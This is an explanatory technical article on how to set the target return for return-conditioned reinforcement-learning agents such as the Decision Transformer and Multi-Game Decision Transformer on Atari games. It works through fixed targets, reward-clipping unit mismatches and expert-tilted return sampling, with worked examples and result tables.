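# Choosing the target return at test time for return-conditioned game agents

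## What the target return is and why it has to be chosen

A return-conditioned agent is a game-playing program that takes a desired score as one of its inputs. It learns from recordings of good and bad play, and outputs the actions that went with such a score in those recordings. The target return is the desired score that a person or another program enters when the agent plays. Changing it can change how well the agent plays, with no further training.

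Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn to act from rewards. Most methods train a program to collect as much reward as it can. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) instead made the reward an input, with agents that follow commands to obtain a given total within a given time. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) built a similar agent from a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) then trained a single network on 41 Atari games.

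### The terms, in one game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player has five lives and moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Destroying a brick earns points, and the number of points depends on its colour. These rules come from the *Breakout* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the software that many researchers use to run Atari games. At each step the agent sees the screen, picks an action (left, right, fire or nothing) and receives a reward equal to the increase in score.

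An episode is one game, usually from the first serve to game over. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that some popular libraries end the episode at each lost life by default, while others continue it. This affects the choice of target, because a modest total for five lives is a very ambitious one for a single life.

The return is the sum of rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. If a player breaks three bricks, for 1, 4 and 7 points, and then loses the last life, the return of the whole game is 1 + 4 + 7 = 12. Just after the first brick, the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, is 11. Many reinforcement-learning methods give later rewards less weight, but the Decision Transformer weights all rewards equally.

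A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has seen. An offline dataset is a fixed collection of recorded play from which an agent learns without playing. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded during the training of DQN, an earlier agent that learned Atari games by trial and error. Lee and colleagues used 100 million steps per game, also from DQN, covering every stage from beginner to expert.

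Most of this work uses clipped rewards instead of the points on the screen. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced DQN, set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, so that one learning rate would suit games with very different scales. The three bricks above have a raw return of 12 but a clipped return of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Clipping discards the size of each reward. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns at least 100 points and a pellet 25, yet both count as 1.

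Lee and colleagues' recordings contain only clipped rewards, so each brick in Breakout counts as 1 regardless of its point value. A target return of 40 therefore means breaking 40 bricks, not scoring 40 points. Researchers still report the final score in points, so the target and the score can be in different units.

### Training on labels from hindsight

For every step of every recorded game, the training software adds up the rewards that followed and labels that step with the sum, so training does not require judging which actions were good. A game in which the player went on to break five more bricks is an example of how to break five more bricks. The network learns P(action | history, return-to-go), the probability of each action given the play so far and the return that followed.

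The six recordings below are invented for illustration. All of them pass through the same Breakout screen, with the ball falling towards the left.

| Recorded game | Action at this screen | Bricks broken afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | right | 5 |
| B | right | 5 |
| C | left | 5 |
| D | left | 40 |
| E | left | 40 |
| F | stay | 40 |

With so few cases, we can apply Srivastava and colleagues' formula by counting. We take the recordings that match both the situation and the requested return, and find the share in which the player chose each action. Their version also matches the number of steps allowed, which the Decision Transformer leaves out. A request for 5 gives "right" with probability 2/3 and "left" with probability 1/3. A request for 40 gives "left" with probability 2/3 and "stay" with probability 1/3.

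Behaviour cloning, the usual baseline, imitates the recorded actions and ignores the last column. It would choose "left" half the time, "right" a third of the time and "stay" otherwise, which mixes the habits of good and bad players.

No row in the table matches a request for 20 or 400, so counting fails for both. With real data it fails almost everywhere, because two games rarely produce exactly the same situation. A neural network still produces an output, by generalising from similar screens and returns. That output may well be sensible for 20 bricks, which lies between recorded results. But the training data contains nothing close to 400, so training does little to determine what the network will do there.

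How much conditioning on the return helps depends on the game. Chen and colleagues trained the same network with the return as an input and without it, which is behaviour cloning. In Breakout, the return-conditioned version averaged 76.9 points and behaviour cloning averaged 40.9. In Qbert, behaviour cloning scored slightly higher, 2,464 against 2,216, but results varied so widely across the three training runs that this difference means little.

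### How the Decision Transformer plays

The network takes the last K steps of the game as input. Each step supplies three tokens, the units that a transformer processes: the return-to-go, the state (here, the recent screens) and the action. The input therefore holds up to 3K tokens, or 90 in Breakout, where K was 30. A small image network converts the screens into a list of numbers, and separate layers do the same for returns and actions. All three tokens of a step receive the same code for that step's position in the episode. A causal mask prevents the transformer from using later tokens when it processes earlier ones. At each state token, the transformer outputs a probability for every action, and training raises the probability of the action that the recorded player took.

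At test time Chen and colleagues run the network in a loop:

1. Set the target return, say 40, and start the game.
2. Give the network the most recent steps, ending with the current return-to-go and the current screen.
3. Pick an action from the probabilities it outputs, and carry it out.
4. Receive the reward and the next screen.
5. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go. After one brick the request falls from 40 to 39.
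6. Add the new values to the window, drop the oldest step if the window is full, and go back to step 2 until the game ends.

When Chen and colleagues cut the window of recent history to a single step, the Breakout score fell by roughly 70%. They suggest that a longer history lets the network infer which of the many recorded players' games it is continuing. If so, the target is not the network's only signal of skill, and a stretch of clumsy play may make further clumsy actions more likely even when the target is high.

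The transformer may be less important than the loop of setting a target return and subtracting rewards from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that a much smaller and simpler network, run with the same loop, matched the Decision Transformer on most of the simulated walking and running tasks tested. The result may not carry over to Atari, given how much worse the Breakout agent did without its history. But it does mean that return-conditioned agents of other designs also have the problem of choosing a target.

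The target return has to be chosen because the label used in training isn't available at test time. In a recorded game, the return-to-go is calculated from what happened next. In a new game, nothing has happened yet, but the network still needs a number in that position. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the trained network as, ideally, a family of policies with one for each target. On that view, entering a target selects which policy plays the game.

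Setting the target return to the largest possible number is risky. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a target that is too high can take the network outside its data, while one that is too low can produce imitations of mediocre games. The right range also differs from game to game. Xu and Lee (2022), in *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, ask how anyone would know that a return is both optimal and reliably achievable in a given game, and they call setting it by hand for each one "non-trivial and rather unscalable".

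### Strongest play or a set level

People use targets for two purposes. In most research, the target is only a means to the strongest possible play, so getting 60 bricks after asking for 40 is not a problem.

The other purpose is to make an agent play at a chosen level. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of computer opponents that match each player's skill, from beginner to expert. A developer could adjust one number instead of training a new agent for every level. The paper also describes animated figures that walk when the target is low and run when it is high. For such uses, 60 bricks when the target is 40 is an error of 20, so Tanaka and colleagues measure success by the average absolute difference between the target and the return the agent earns.

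The two purposes can require different training. Srivastava and colleagues trained their agents on only the best episodes to push them towards high returns, and note that such agents may not reliably obey requests for low ones. A developer also cannot directly request an opponent that scores about 200 points if clipping makes the agent count only scoring events.

### Comparing scores across games

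A raw score means little to someone who doesn't know the game, so researchers rescale it. The human-normalised score is the agent's score minus the random-play score, divided by the human reference score minus the random-play score. In Chen and colleagues' Breakout results, random play earns 2 points and a professional gamer 30, so the agent's 76.9 becomes (76.9 − 2) / (30 − 2) = 2.675, or 267.5%. In Seaquest, where the gamer scores 42,055, the same method reaches 2.5%. Neither percentage measures how close the agent came to the best possible score.

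With scores so far apart, a plain average over many games mostly reflects a few very high results. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For example, the normalised scores 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6 and 11 have a plain mean of 2.0 but an IQM of (0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.1) / 4 = 0.8. The median also resists extreme values, but it would not change if nearly half of the games scored zero, and it takes more training runs to estimate accurately. The IQM is still used, for instance in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), which tests Atari agents on modified games.

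The IQM does not change if a way of choosing the target makes play even worse in games that were already in the bottom quarter. It also cannot make up for a lack of repeated training. Lee and colleagues trained each of their models only once because of the cost, so their IQM covers many games but does not show how much a second training run would have differed.

### Four ways to choose

A person can fix one target return for each game before play begins, as Chen and colleagues did. Lee and colleagues instead have the software draw the target from the network's own predictions of the return, with extra weight on high values. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, fit that weight to each game using the returns in its recordings. The software can also change the target during play, either by subtracting rewards as they arrive or by making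 a new forecast at every step, as in the system for timing app notifications in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025).

These methods overlap in practice. Chen and colleagues start from a fixed number and then subtract from it, while Lee and colleagues draw a new target at every step.

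## Setting one number before the game starts

The simplest scheme sets one target return for each game, then only subtracts rewards from it as the agent receives them. The target can be an expert's score, the best return in the offline dataset, a multiple of that return, or the average return over the best recorded episodes.

### The Decision Transformer's targets

For Atari, Chen and colleagues tried target returns of 1, 3 and 5 times the highest return in the dataset and kept one target per game. The table shows the chosen targets and the resulting scores in points. The ± figures give the spread across three training runs.

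| Game | Target return | Approximate multiple of dataset maximum | Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 1 | 76.9 ± 27.3 | 40.9 ± 17.3 |
| Pong | 20 | 1 | 17.1 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 7.2 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | 5 | 2,215.8 ± 1,523.7 | 2,464.1 ± 1,948.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | 5 | 1,129.3 ± 189.0 | 968.6 ± 133.8 |

The target return helped in Breakout and Pong but not in Qbert. In Seaquest, the return-conditioned agent's lead over behaviour cloning is about as large as the spread between runs.

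Another way to aim high is to drop the target and imitate only the best recorded games. In Breakout, behaviour cloning on the best 10%, 25% and 40% of the data scored 10.0, 22.6 and 32.3 points, all below the 40.9 it scored with all the data. The dataset was small, so discarding weaker games probably left too little to learn from. A return-conditioned agent can learn from all the games and still aim for the results of the best ones.

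Comparing multiples of the maximum requires playing the real game with each one, which is not always possible when only recordings are available. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there are more principled ways to choose the target.

The rule was different for control tasks, in which the agent moves a simulated robot. The target was an expert's score: 3,600 for Hopper (a one-legged robot), 5,000 for Walker (two legs) and 50 for Reacher (an arm). For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the target was 6,000, about half the expert level, because its dataset contained no expert play. An expert's score is a safer target when some of the recordings come close to it.

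### What later papers set

*Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba* (Yan, 2024) compares the Decision Transformer with a version built on Mamba, a different type of sequence network. Yan set the target to five times the highest return in the dataset for all 12 Atari games tested, partly for consistency and partly on what Yan calls a "naive assumption" that optimistic starting values help, as they do in some older reinforcement-learning methods. Yan leaves open whether optimistic targets also help return-conditioned agents.

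In Pong the rule gives a target of 105, although a game ends when one side reaches 21 points. Even after a perfect game the remaining target would be 84, so the network never receives a value it saw in training. The agent still played reasonably well. The next table compares Yan's results with those Chen and colleagues obtained with the same ten-step window. Scores are human-normalised percentages.

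| Game | Target, Chen and colleagues | Score | Target, Yan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 183.2 ± 32.1 | 520 | 309.1 ± 97.4 |
| Pong | 20 | 32.2 ± 51.9 | 105 | 71.6 ± 26.8 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 38.2 ± 11.6 | 3,200 | 37.0 ± 11.4 |
| Seaquest | 1,150 | 2.0 ± 0.4 | 1,570 | 2.1 ± 0.4 |

The higher targets didn't obviously hurt scores in Breakout or Pong. But the two papers also used different batch sizes and different samples of the recordings, so the table can't show that the higher targets caused the higher scores. Testing that would require running one trained agent at several targets.

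Using the same target for both networks also limits Yan's main comparison. The Decision Transformer scored higher in 8 of the 12 games, but each network might do best at a different target.

Papers from 2026 still use fixed numbers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, write that people generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum return. They also warn that targets that are too high or too low make play worse. They use 7,200 for Hopper and 12,000 for HalfCheetah, twice the 2021 figures, while Walker stays at 5,000. For three tasks with a simulated hand, they use 10,000 (Pen), 30,000 (Hammer) and 6,000 (Door). They list one target per task, even though the recordings for each walking or running task come in three levels of quality. They give no rule for choosing a target for a new task.

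In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) kept the 2021 targets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker but trained on newer recordings. With a target of 6,000 in HalfCheetah, their ordinary Decision Transformer averaged 7,900 after training on expert play and 7,380 after training on medium-quality play. In Walker, it averaged about 6,000 with a target of 5,000. The experiment was meant to check that a new memory system did no harm, and the old targets may be good enough for that. But a target that the agent passes so easily no longer represents the best play available, and a higher one might have produced better results.

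### Deriving the target from the best episodes

A dataset's maximum return depends on a single game. Chen et al. and Yan each drew a random 1% of the same DQN recordings. In Qbert, the maximum was roughly 500 in Chen et al.'s sample, judging by the target, and 640 in Yan's. With a multiplier of 5, the targets differ by about 700.

Srivastava and colleagues use an average instead. Their agents keep playing during training, and the software stores the best episodes so far. To set the next command, it takes a fixed number of episodes with the highest returns and calculates three values: the mean return M, the standard deviation S of those returns, and the mean length of the episodes. It then draws the desired return evenly from the range between M and M + S:

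desired return ~ U[M, M + S]

The mean length becomes the desired number of steps. When the researchers test the agent, they request M itself.

Suppose the agent broke 34, 38, 40, 42 and 46 bricks in its five best Breakout games so far. The mean M is 40, and the standard deviation S is √(((−6)² + (−2)² + 0² + 2² + 6²) / 5) = 4. During training, the software requests between 40 and 44 bricks. If some new games are better than the stored ones, M rises and so do the next requests. In a test, the software requests 40 bricks.

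Requesting M assumes that the agent can repeat what it has recently achieved. Srivastava and colleagues note that this can fail in highly random environments. They also cap the desired return at an estimate of the highest return achievable. Without the cap, subtracting a negative reward would raise the desired return.

*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) derives its rule by solving for the behaviour with the highest expected return that stays close to the recorded behaviour. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution multiplies the probability of each recorded game by exp(Z/β), where Z is the game's return and β controls how strongly the formula favours high returns.

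This solution splits into two parts. The first is how to play for a given return, which stays as it was in the recordings, so ordinary training on hindsight labels is enough to learn it. The second is how often to request each return:

p_new(Z) ∝ p_old(Z) × exp(Z/β)

In this derivation, the whole improvement over the recorded play comes from requesting high returns more often.

We apply the formula to the same five games, with equal starting probabilities and β = 4. Relative to the best game, the weights are e^−3, e^−2, e^−1.5, e^−1 and 1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.03, 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.56. The mean return rises from 40 to 43.5, and the standard deviation is about 3.2. A smaller β would move the mean closer to 46.

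In practice, Kumar and colleagues use a normal distribution for the targets. They update its mean and variance with a soft maximum (a smooth function dominated by the largest values) of the returns seen so far. At test time, they request the mean plus one standard deviation, about 46.7 in our example.

The rules therefore give very different targets for the same five games:

| Rule | Target in a test |
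|---|---|
| Mean of the best five | 40 |
| Best return | 46 |
| Reweighted mean plus one standard deviation | about 46.7 |
| Five times the best return | 230 |

The rules in both papers were designed mainly for agents that keep playing. If such an agent misses an ambitious target, the software labels the episode with the return the agent earned and adds the episode to the training data. An agent trained only on a fixed dataset can't correct itself this way. Its developer can still calculate M or a reweighted mean from the dataset, but a poor target will remain in use until someone changes it.

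Kumar and colleagues also trained on fixed datasets from a mediocre agent. The version that takes a return as its input did about as well as behaviour cloning. Another version, which takes an advantage (how much better an action turns out than the usual result from that situation), did better than the average of its dataset. So a well-founded formula for the target return does not guarantee a gain over plain imitation.

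### Keeping the units consistent

The target and the rewards that the software subtracts from it must be in the same units as the training returns. The code that Chen and colleagues released appears to mix two units.

To make the training labels, the code adds up the rewards stored in the DQN recordings without changing them. The code does not specify whether those stored rewards are clipped, but the published numbers are strong evidence that they are. The best Qbert game in the dataset had a return of roughly 500, yet behaviour cloning on the same data averaged 2,464 points. Yan lists dataset maxima of 190 for Hero and 32 for BattleZone, which make sense only as counts of scoring events, since random play earns 1,027 and 2,360 points in these games.

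During a test, the same code subtracts the game's raw points from the target. Suppose the agent starts Breakout with a target of 90 and breaks bricks worth 1, 4 and 7 points. The target falls to 78, but it should fall only to 87 because each brick should count as 1. Pong is not affected because every point there already counts as 1.

As a result, the requested return falls too quickly. In Qbert, a target of 500 would reach zero after 500 points and then turn negative, but the labels can't be negative in a game that never takes points away. A target of 2,500 lasts longer. If the main experiments used the same test loop, an average game ended with about 284 left in Qbert and 321 in Seaquest. A multiple of 5 may have worked in these two games because it made up for the difference in units. This is only an inference from the numbers, and running the agent with clipped rewards subtracted would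 test it.

The released code also contains different targets from those used for the main results, 14,000 for Qbert and 1,150 for Seaquest. Chen and colleagues used these when they varied the length of the window, and report that changing the targets made no significant difference. In Qbert, with a window of 30 steps, the human-normalised score was 25.1% with a target of 14,000 and 15.4% with 2,500, but the runs varied too much to show that either target was better. The 14,000 target is close to the professional gamer's score of 13,455 points, but as a count of scoring events it is about 28 times the best recorded game.

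The mismatch can become large, as Yan's Hero result shows. The initial target was 950, but the Decision Transformer's normalised score of 30.4% corresponds to roughly 10,000 points. If the test loop subtracted raw points, the remaining target was negative for most of the game and ended near −9,000. The agent's normalised score was still about four times that of the Mamba version, so good play doesn't prove that the target was in the right units or that the network was following it.

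A developer can avoid the problem by clipping each test reward before subtracting it from the target and keeping a separate total of raw points for the final score. The dataset maximum should come from the training labels, and the released code prints the largest label when it builds the dataset. Kumar and colleagues discount later rewards when they calculate returns, so an undiscounted total would be the wrong target for their agents.

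### What a fixed target costs

A fixed target needs no extra network, no further training and almost no computation during play. It also makes tests easy to repeat, because every run starts with the same target.

The drawback is having to choose the number. Tatematsu and Wachi argue that existing ways of setting targets rely heavily on human expertise, which is a problem when people know little about a particular game. Xu and Lee point out that the work also grows with the number of games. Trying three multiples in each of 41 games would mean testing 123 settings. This objection is weaker for the dataset maximum and the mean of the best episodes, because a program can compute both. Someone still has to decide how many episodes to average or whether to multiply the result.

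A number chosen in advance also doesn't reflect how the game is going. Suppose a Breakout agent starts with a target of 90 bricks, breaks 10 and loses four of its five lives. If the units are handled correctly, the remaining target is 80, the same as if the agent had broken 10 bricks without losing a life. Subtraction accounts for the points collected but not for the remaining chances to score, so a target that was realistic at the start can become almost impossible.

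## Drawing the target from the agent's own return predictions

Lee and colleagues' Multi-Game Decision Transformer draws its target return from its own predictions, so nobody has to choose a number for each game. At every step, the network estimates how likely each possible return is. The software then shifts these probabilities towards high returns and draws the target from them. The predictions can take into account what is on the screen, such as the number of lives left in Breakout.

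### The shortest-path example

Chen and colleagues had tried a similar idea in 2021 on a toy problem, finding the shortest route to a goal on a random graph of 20 points. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal, so the return was the negative of the path length. The training data was 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each, with no expert demonstrations.

In this example the network predicted returns as well as actions. A target drawn directly from the predictions would usually have been a typical random-walk length. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied the predicted probability of each length by a prior (a set of weights fixed in advance) that favours short paths, raised to the tenth power:

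new P(k) ∝ predicted P(k) × (T + 1 − k)^10

Here k is the length of the path and T is the maximum length, 10. A three-step path has a weight of 8^10, about 110 times the weight of a six-step path, 5^10. A length with a predicted probability of zero stays at zero, however short it is. With this prior, the agent's paths were nearly as short as possible.

The strength of the preference varies with length. One step is favored over two by a factor of only 2.9, but nine steps are favored over ten by a factor of 1,024. Lee and colleagues' later formula applies the same factor to every extra point of return.

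### Putting the observation before the return

A transformer with a causal mask predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the order of the tokens determines what it can use. The two Atari agents order each step differently:

- Decision Transformer: return-to-go, observation, action
- Multi-Game Decision Transformer: observation, return-to-go, action, reward

If the return came first, the network would have to predict it before receiving the current screen. On the first step of a game, it would have no information, not even which of the 41 games it was playing. Putting the observation before the return solves this, because the network can then predict the return from the screen and the action from both.

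In training, the hindsight label is now both the correct answer when the network predicts the return and an input when the network predicts the action. The network therefore learns two probabilities, P(R | history) for the return and P(action | R, history) for the action, which the software can use separately during play. The history includes the current screen.

A transformer of this kind chooses from a fixed list of tokens, so Lee and colleagues round returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100, a range they chose because it covers most of the returns in the recordings. That makes 121 values, as in their pseudocode, although they give the number as 120 in their appendix.

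Returns in some games go well above 100. In Qbert, for example, the best return in Yan's sample was 640. The paper does not specify how the software labels returns above 100. If it labels them all 100, that label means "100 or more", and the agent can't aim for 600 more scoring events rather than 150.

### Deriving the high-return tilt

The recordings mix beginners with experts, and so do the network's predictions. What the software needs is P(R | expert), the probability of each return if an expert were playing from this point. Bayes' rule connects it to the predictions:

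P(R | expert) = P(expert | R) × P(R) / P(expert)

Every term also depends on the play so far. P(expert | R) is the probability that play was expert, given that it went on to earn R. Nobody labelled the recordings as expert or not, and Lee and colleagues do not train a classifier to do it. They assume a formula:

P(expert | R) ∝ exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

R_low is −20, R_high is 100, and κ, which sets the strength of the tilt, is 10. Taking logarithms gives the rule that the software applies:

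log P(R | expert) = log P(R) + κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

The constant collects everything that does not depend on R, and it disappears when the software rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose that play earning 100 is certain to be expert. The formula then gives play earning 88 a probability of e^−1, or 0.37, of being expert, and play earning 76 a probability of 0.14. Each extra point multiplies a return's weight by e^(10/120), about 1.087, and the whole range multiplies it by e^10, about 22,000.

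The paper also gives a shorter version of the formula, exp(κR), without rescaling, but the pseudocode uses the rescaled version. With κ = 10, the shorter version would multiply the weight by about 22,000 for each additional point, and the agent would almost always request the highest return that had any noticeable predicted probability.

The rescaled rule has the same form as Kumar and colleagues' weight of exp(Z/β), with β = 120/10 = 12. But Kumar and colleagues apply their weights to returns across the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues apply theirs to a prediction for the current situation, so a lost life can lower the next target.

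In three of the six invented Breakout recordings from the introduction, the player went on to break 5 bricks, and in the other three, 40, so an accurate network would give each return a probability of one half. The tilt raises the probability of 40 to 95%. The next table compares the resulting actions.

| Action | Behaviour cloning | With the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 65% |
| Stay | 17% | 32% |
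| Right | 33% | 3% |

Nobody had to enter 40. The software found it in the predictions, and "right", which only ever led to 5 bricks, almost disappeared.

The table also illustrates a general result. If the network's probabilities are consistent with each other, drawing a tilted return and then an action is equivalent to this:

P(action | expert) ∝ P(action) × average of exp(R/12) after that action

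So the method amounts to behaviour cloning with extra weight on actions that led to high returns. With κ = 0, it is just imitation. The weight is an average of an exponential of the return, so a few very high returns can outweigh many low ones, which is a problem in games of chance.

### The algorithm, step by step

The network receives the last four frames of the game. It divides each into 36 patches and adds a return, an action and a reward, which makes 4 × (36 + 3) = 156 tokens. Lee and colleagues then repeat the following steps:

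1. Compute a logit for each of the 121 returns. A logit is a log-probability before the software has rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Add 10 × (R + 20) / 120 to each logit. The addition is 0 for a return of −20 and 10 for a return of 100.
3. Draw a return at random from the resulting probabilities.
4. Insert it into the sequence as the target, and compute a logit for each of the 18 joystick actions.
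5. Draw an action and carry it out.
6. Add the reward and the next screen to the sequence, drop the oldest step, and start again.

The software never subtracts rewards from the target. This avoids the mismatch of units described earlier, because every new target comes from predictions in the same units as the training labels. The rewards in the sequence must still be −1, 0 or 1, as in training.

Drawing a new target at every step also lets the target jump, for example from 50 to 100 to 20 over three steps, even when the screen changes little. A very high target may therefore not last. But if 100 has a 30% chance of being drawn on each step and the predictions stay the same, there is a 97% chance of drawing it at least once in ten steps.

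The earlier targets remain in the sequence and can influence later predictions. Lee and colleagues also tried regenerating all the targets in the window at each step, which removes the need to store them. They found that this worked well, so the agent doesn't seem to need a record of its earlier targets.

### What happens to a rare return

The tilt multiplies probabilities, so it can't produce a return to which the network assigns zero probability. Lee and colleagues describe the resulting targets as "high-but-plausible". How plausible they are depends on the network's predictions for rare outcomes.

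Suppose the network predicts only four possible returns. The weights below are e^(10 × (R + 20) / 120).

| Return | Predicted probability | Weight | Probability × weight | After the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 12.2 | 6.1 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 28.0 | 11.2 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 341.5 | 33.8 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 22,026 | 22.0 | 0.30 |

The average target return rises from 18 to 57. A return with a predicted probability of one in a thousand becomes the target almost a third of the time.

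This makes the target sensitive to small prediction errors. If the network gave a return of 100 a probability of 0.01, adjusting the probability of 50 to compensate, the software would request 100 in 82% of cases. With a probability of 0.0001, it would do so in 4%. The network has few examples from which to learn whether a result happens once in a hundred games or once in ten thousand, and equally few from which to learn the actions that go with it.

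### The percentile cutoff

Lee and colleagues draw both returns and actions from only "the top 85th percentile logits", a step the example leaves out. The idea comes from nucleus sampling, which prevents language models from choosing very unlikely words by keeping only the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, which here would be 85%.

The phrase could also mean that the software ranks all 121 logits and keeps those above the 85th percentile, which would leave 18 returns regardless of how likely they were. The same calculation would leave three of the 18 actions.

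Nor does the paper specify whether the cutoff comes before or after the tilt. The appendix describes the cutoff, but the pseudocode omits it. The order can matter a great deal, as the same four returns show under nucleus sampling:

| Procedure | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Average request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, unchanged | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 18 |
| Tilt only | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 57 |
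| Cutoff, then tilt | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Tilt, then cutoff | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 61 |

If the software applies the cutoff first, it discards returns of 50 and 100 before the tilt can raise their probability, because the two most common returns already account for 90% of the total. The average requested return is then slightly lower than the average of the unchanged predictions. If the software applies the tilt first, the cutoff removes the lowest return instead, which raises the average request.

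Under the ranking interpretation, the four-return example wouldn't change, because it has fewer than 18 possible returns. But a real network gives a nonzero probability to all 121 returns, so cutting first would usually leave a band of common returns and remove a one-in-a-thousand return. Tilting first could keep that rare return.

Depending on the order of the steps, the cutoff either protects the agent from extreme requests or has no effect on them. Lee, Nachum and colleagues link to the code and the trained networks on the project's web page, *multi game Transformers*. Anyone who reproduces the method should take the order from the code, since the written description fits both orders.

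### Keeping the largest of 128 draws

Lee and colleagues also tried a version without κ. It draws 128 returns from the network's predictions, with no tilt or cutoff, and uses the largest as the target.

The draws use an inverse temperature of 0.75, which means raising each probability to the power of 0.75 and rescaling. This flattens the distribution and makes rare returns more likely. In the four-return example, the probability of 100 rises from 0.1% to 0.44% on each draw.

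With 128 draws, the chance of getting at least one 100 is 1 − (1 − 0.0044)^128, or about 43%. Otherwise the largest draw is almost certainly 50, so the average request is about 72, even higher than with the tilt.

The largest of 128 draws has a roughly even chance of exceeding the 99.5th percentile, since 0.995^128 is close to one half. On average it reaches about the 99.2nd percentile. These percentiles are for the flattened distribution, and the same return is usually rarer in the original predictions.

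This version depends on how rare a return is, while the tilt depends on how many points it is worth. The difference is large in games with few scoring events. Suppose the possible returns are 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The tilt raises the probability of requesting 3 only from 10% to 11%, because two extra points matter little on a 120-point scale. By contrast, the largest of 128 draws is almost always 3.

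Lee and colleagues report that the two versions worked similarly well, but give no separate scores for the second. If that is true of each game, then two very different sets of targets led to similar play in some games. Alternatively, each version may have been better in some games, and the differences cancelled out. Per-game scores would distinguish the two explanations.

The version without κ still requires tuning the number of draws and the temperature. It also used a different cutoff for actions, the top 50th percentile, so comparing the two versions does not test the choice of target alone.

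### Results in 41 games

Lee and colleagues trained the main network, which has 200 million parameters, on 4.1 billion recorded steps from 41 games. The network played 16 episodes of each game, and they averaged the scores. The interquartile mean was 126% of the human reference, compared with 101% for the training data.

They also compared the average of the agent's best three episodes with the best recorded score in each game, and the agent's average was clearly higher in several games. So the agent wasn't only reproducing the better half of its recordings. Agents that specialise in a single game still scored higher overall.

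For comparison with behaviour cloning, Lee and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size without return tokens. They report that the return-conditioned agent did better in 31 of the 41 games. In their raw scores it is ahead in 35, although some leads are tiny, such as 101.5 against 101.0 in Amidar. The paper does not explain the difference between the two counts. The next table shows some of the raw scores.

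| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 3,105,342 | 4,238 |
| Seaquest | 5,174 | 1,176 |
| Demon Attack | 23,768 | 7,871 |
| Breakout | 291 | 186 |
| Qbert | 13,734 | 11,277 |
| Freeway | 30.4 | 29.8 |
| Carnival | 2,214 | 2,987 |
| Bank Heist | 5 | 63 |
| Double Dunk | −10.6 | −1.5 |

The gains vary greatly from game to game. Behaviour cloning scored higher in the last three games of the table and in Ice Hockey, Video Pinball and Wizard of Wor. Double Dunk and Ice Hockey are played against an opponent, so a high recorded return may partly reflect the opponent's mistakes.

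If drawing from untilted predictions is equivalent to imitation, the gap between the return-conditioned and behaviour-cloning agents should be a fair estimate of how much the tilt helps. But the two networks were also trained differently. Lee and colleagues argue that predicting returns and rewards helps a network learn useful features of a game, and the behaviour-cloning network had no returns to predict. Running the return-conditioned network with κ = 0 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't report that test. It also doesn't compare the tilt with a fixed target for each game in the same network.

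The choice of games probably also helped. Lee and colleagues selected games in which DQN did much better than random play, so each game's recordings include skilled episodes that the tilt can favour. The results don't show how the method would perform on recordings that contain only poor play.

The tests did not use sticky actions, a setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action to add randomness. This choice was meant to reduce variation between episodes. It makes the games more predictable, which should make a rare success easier to repeat.

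Lee and colleagues trained most of the networks only once, but they trained a smaller version, with 40 million parameters, five times. Its interquartile mean averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the large network varies about as much, its 25-point lead over the training data is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller network did not match the training data with the same κ, so the tilt alone is not enough to surpass it.

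The method may also work without a transformer. Lee and colleagues built a version from convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. One part predicted the return, and another predicted the action from the screen and the return. This version scored below the transformer but above conservative Q-learning, a standard method for learning from recordings, at every size they tested with the same type of image network.

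### Tilting or discarding the weaker games

A simpler way to favour high returns is to discard low-return episodes before training. Lee and colleagues tested this with the 40-million-parameter networks, keeping only the top 10% of episodes by return in each game.

Behaviour cloning improved when it was trained only on these episodes. The same kind of selection had made it much worse on Chen and colleagues' far smaller Breakout dataset.

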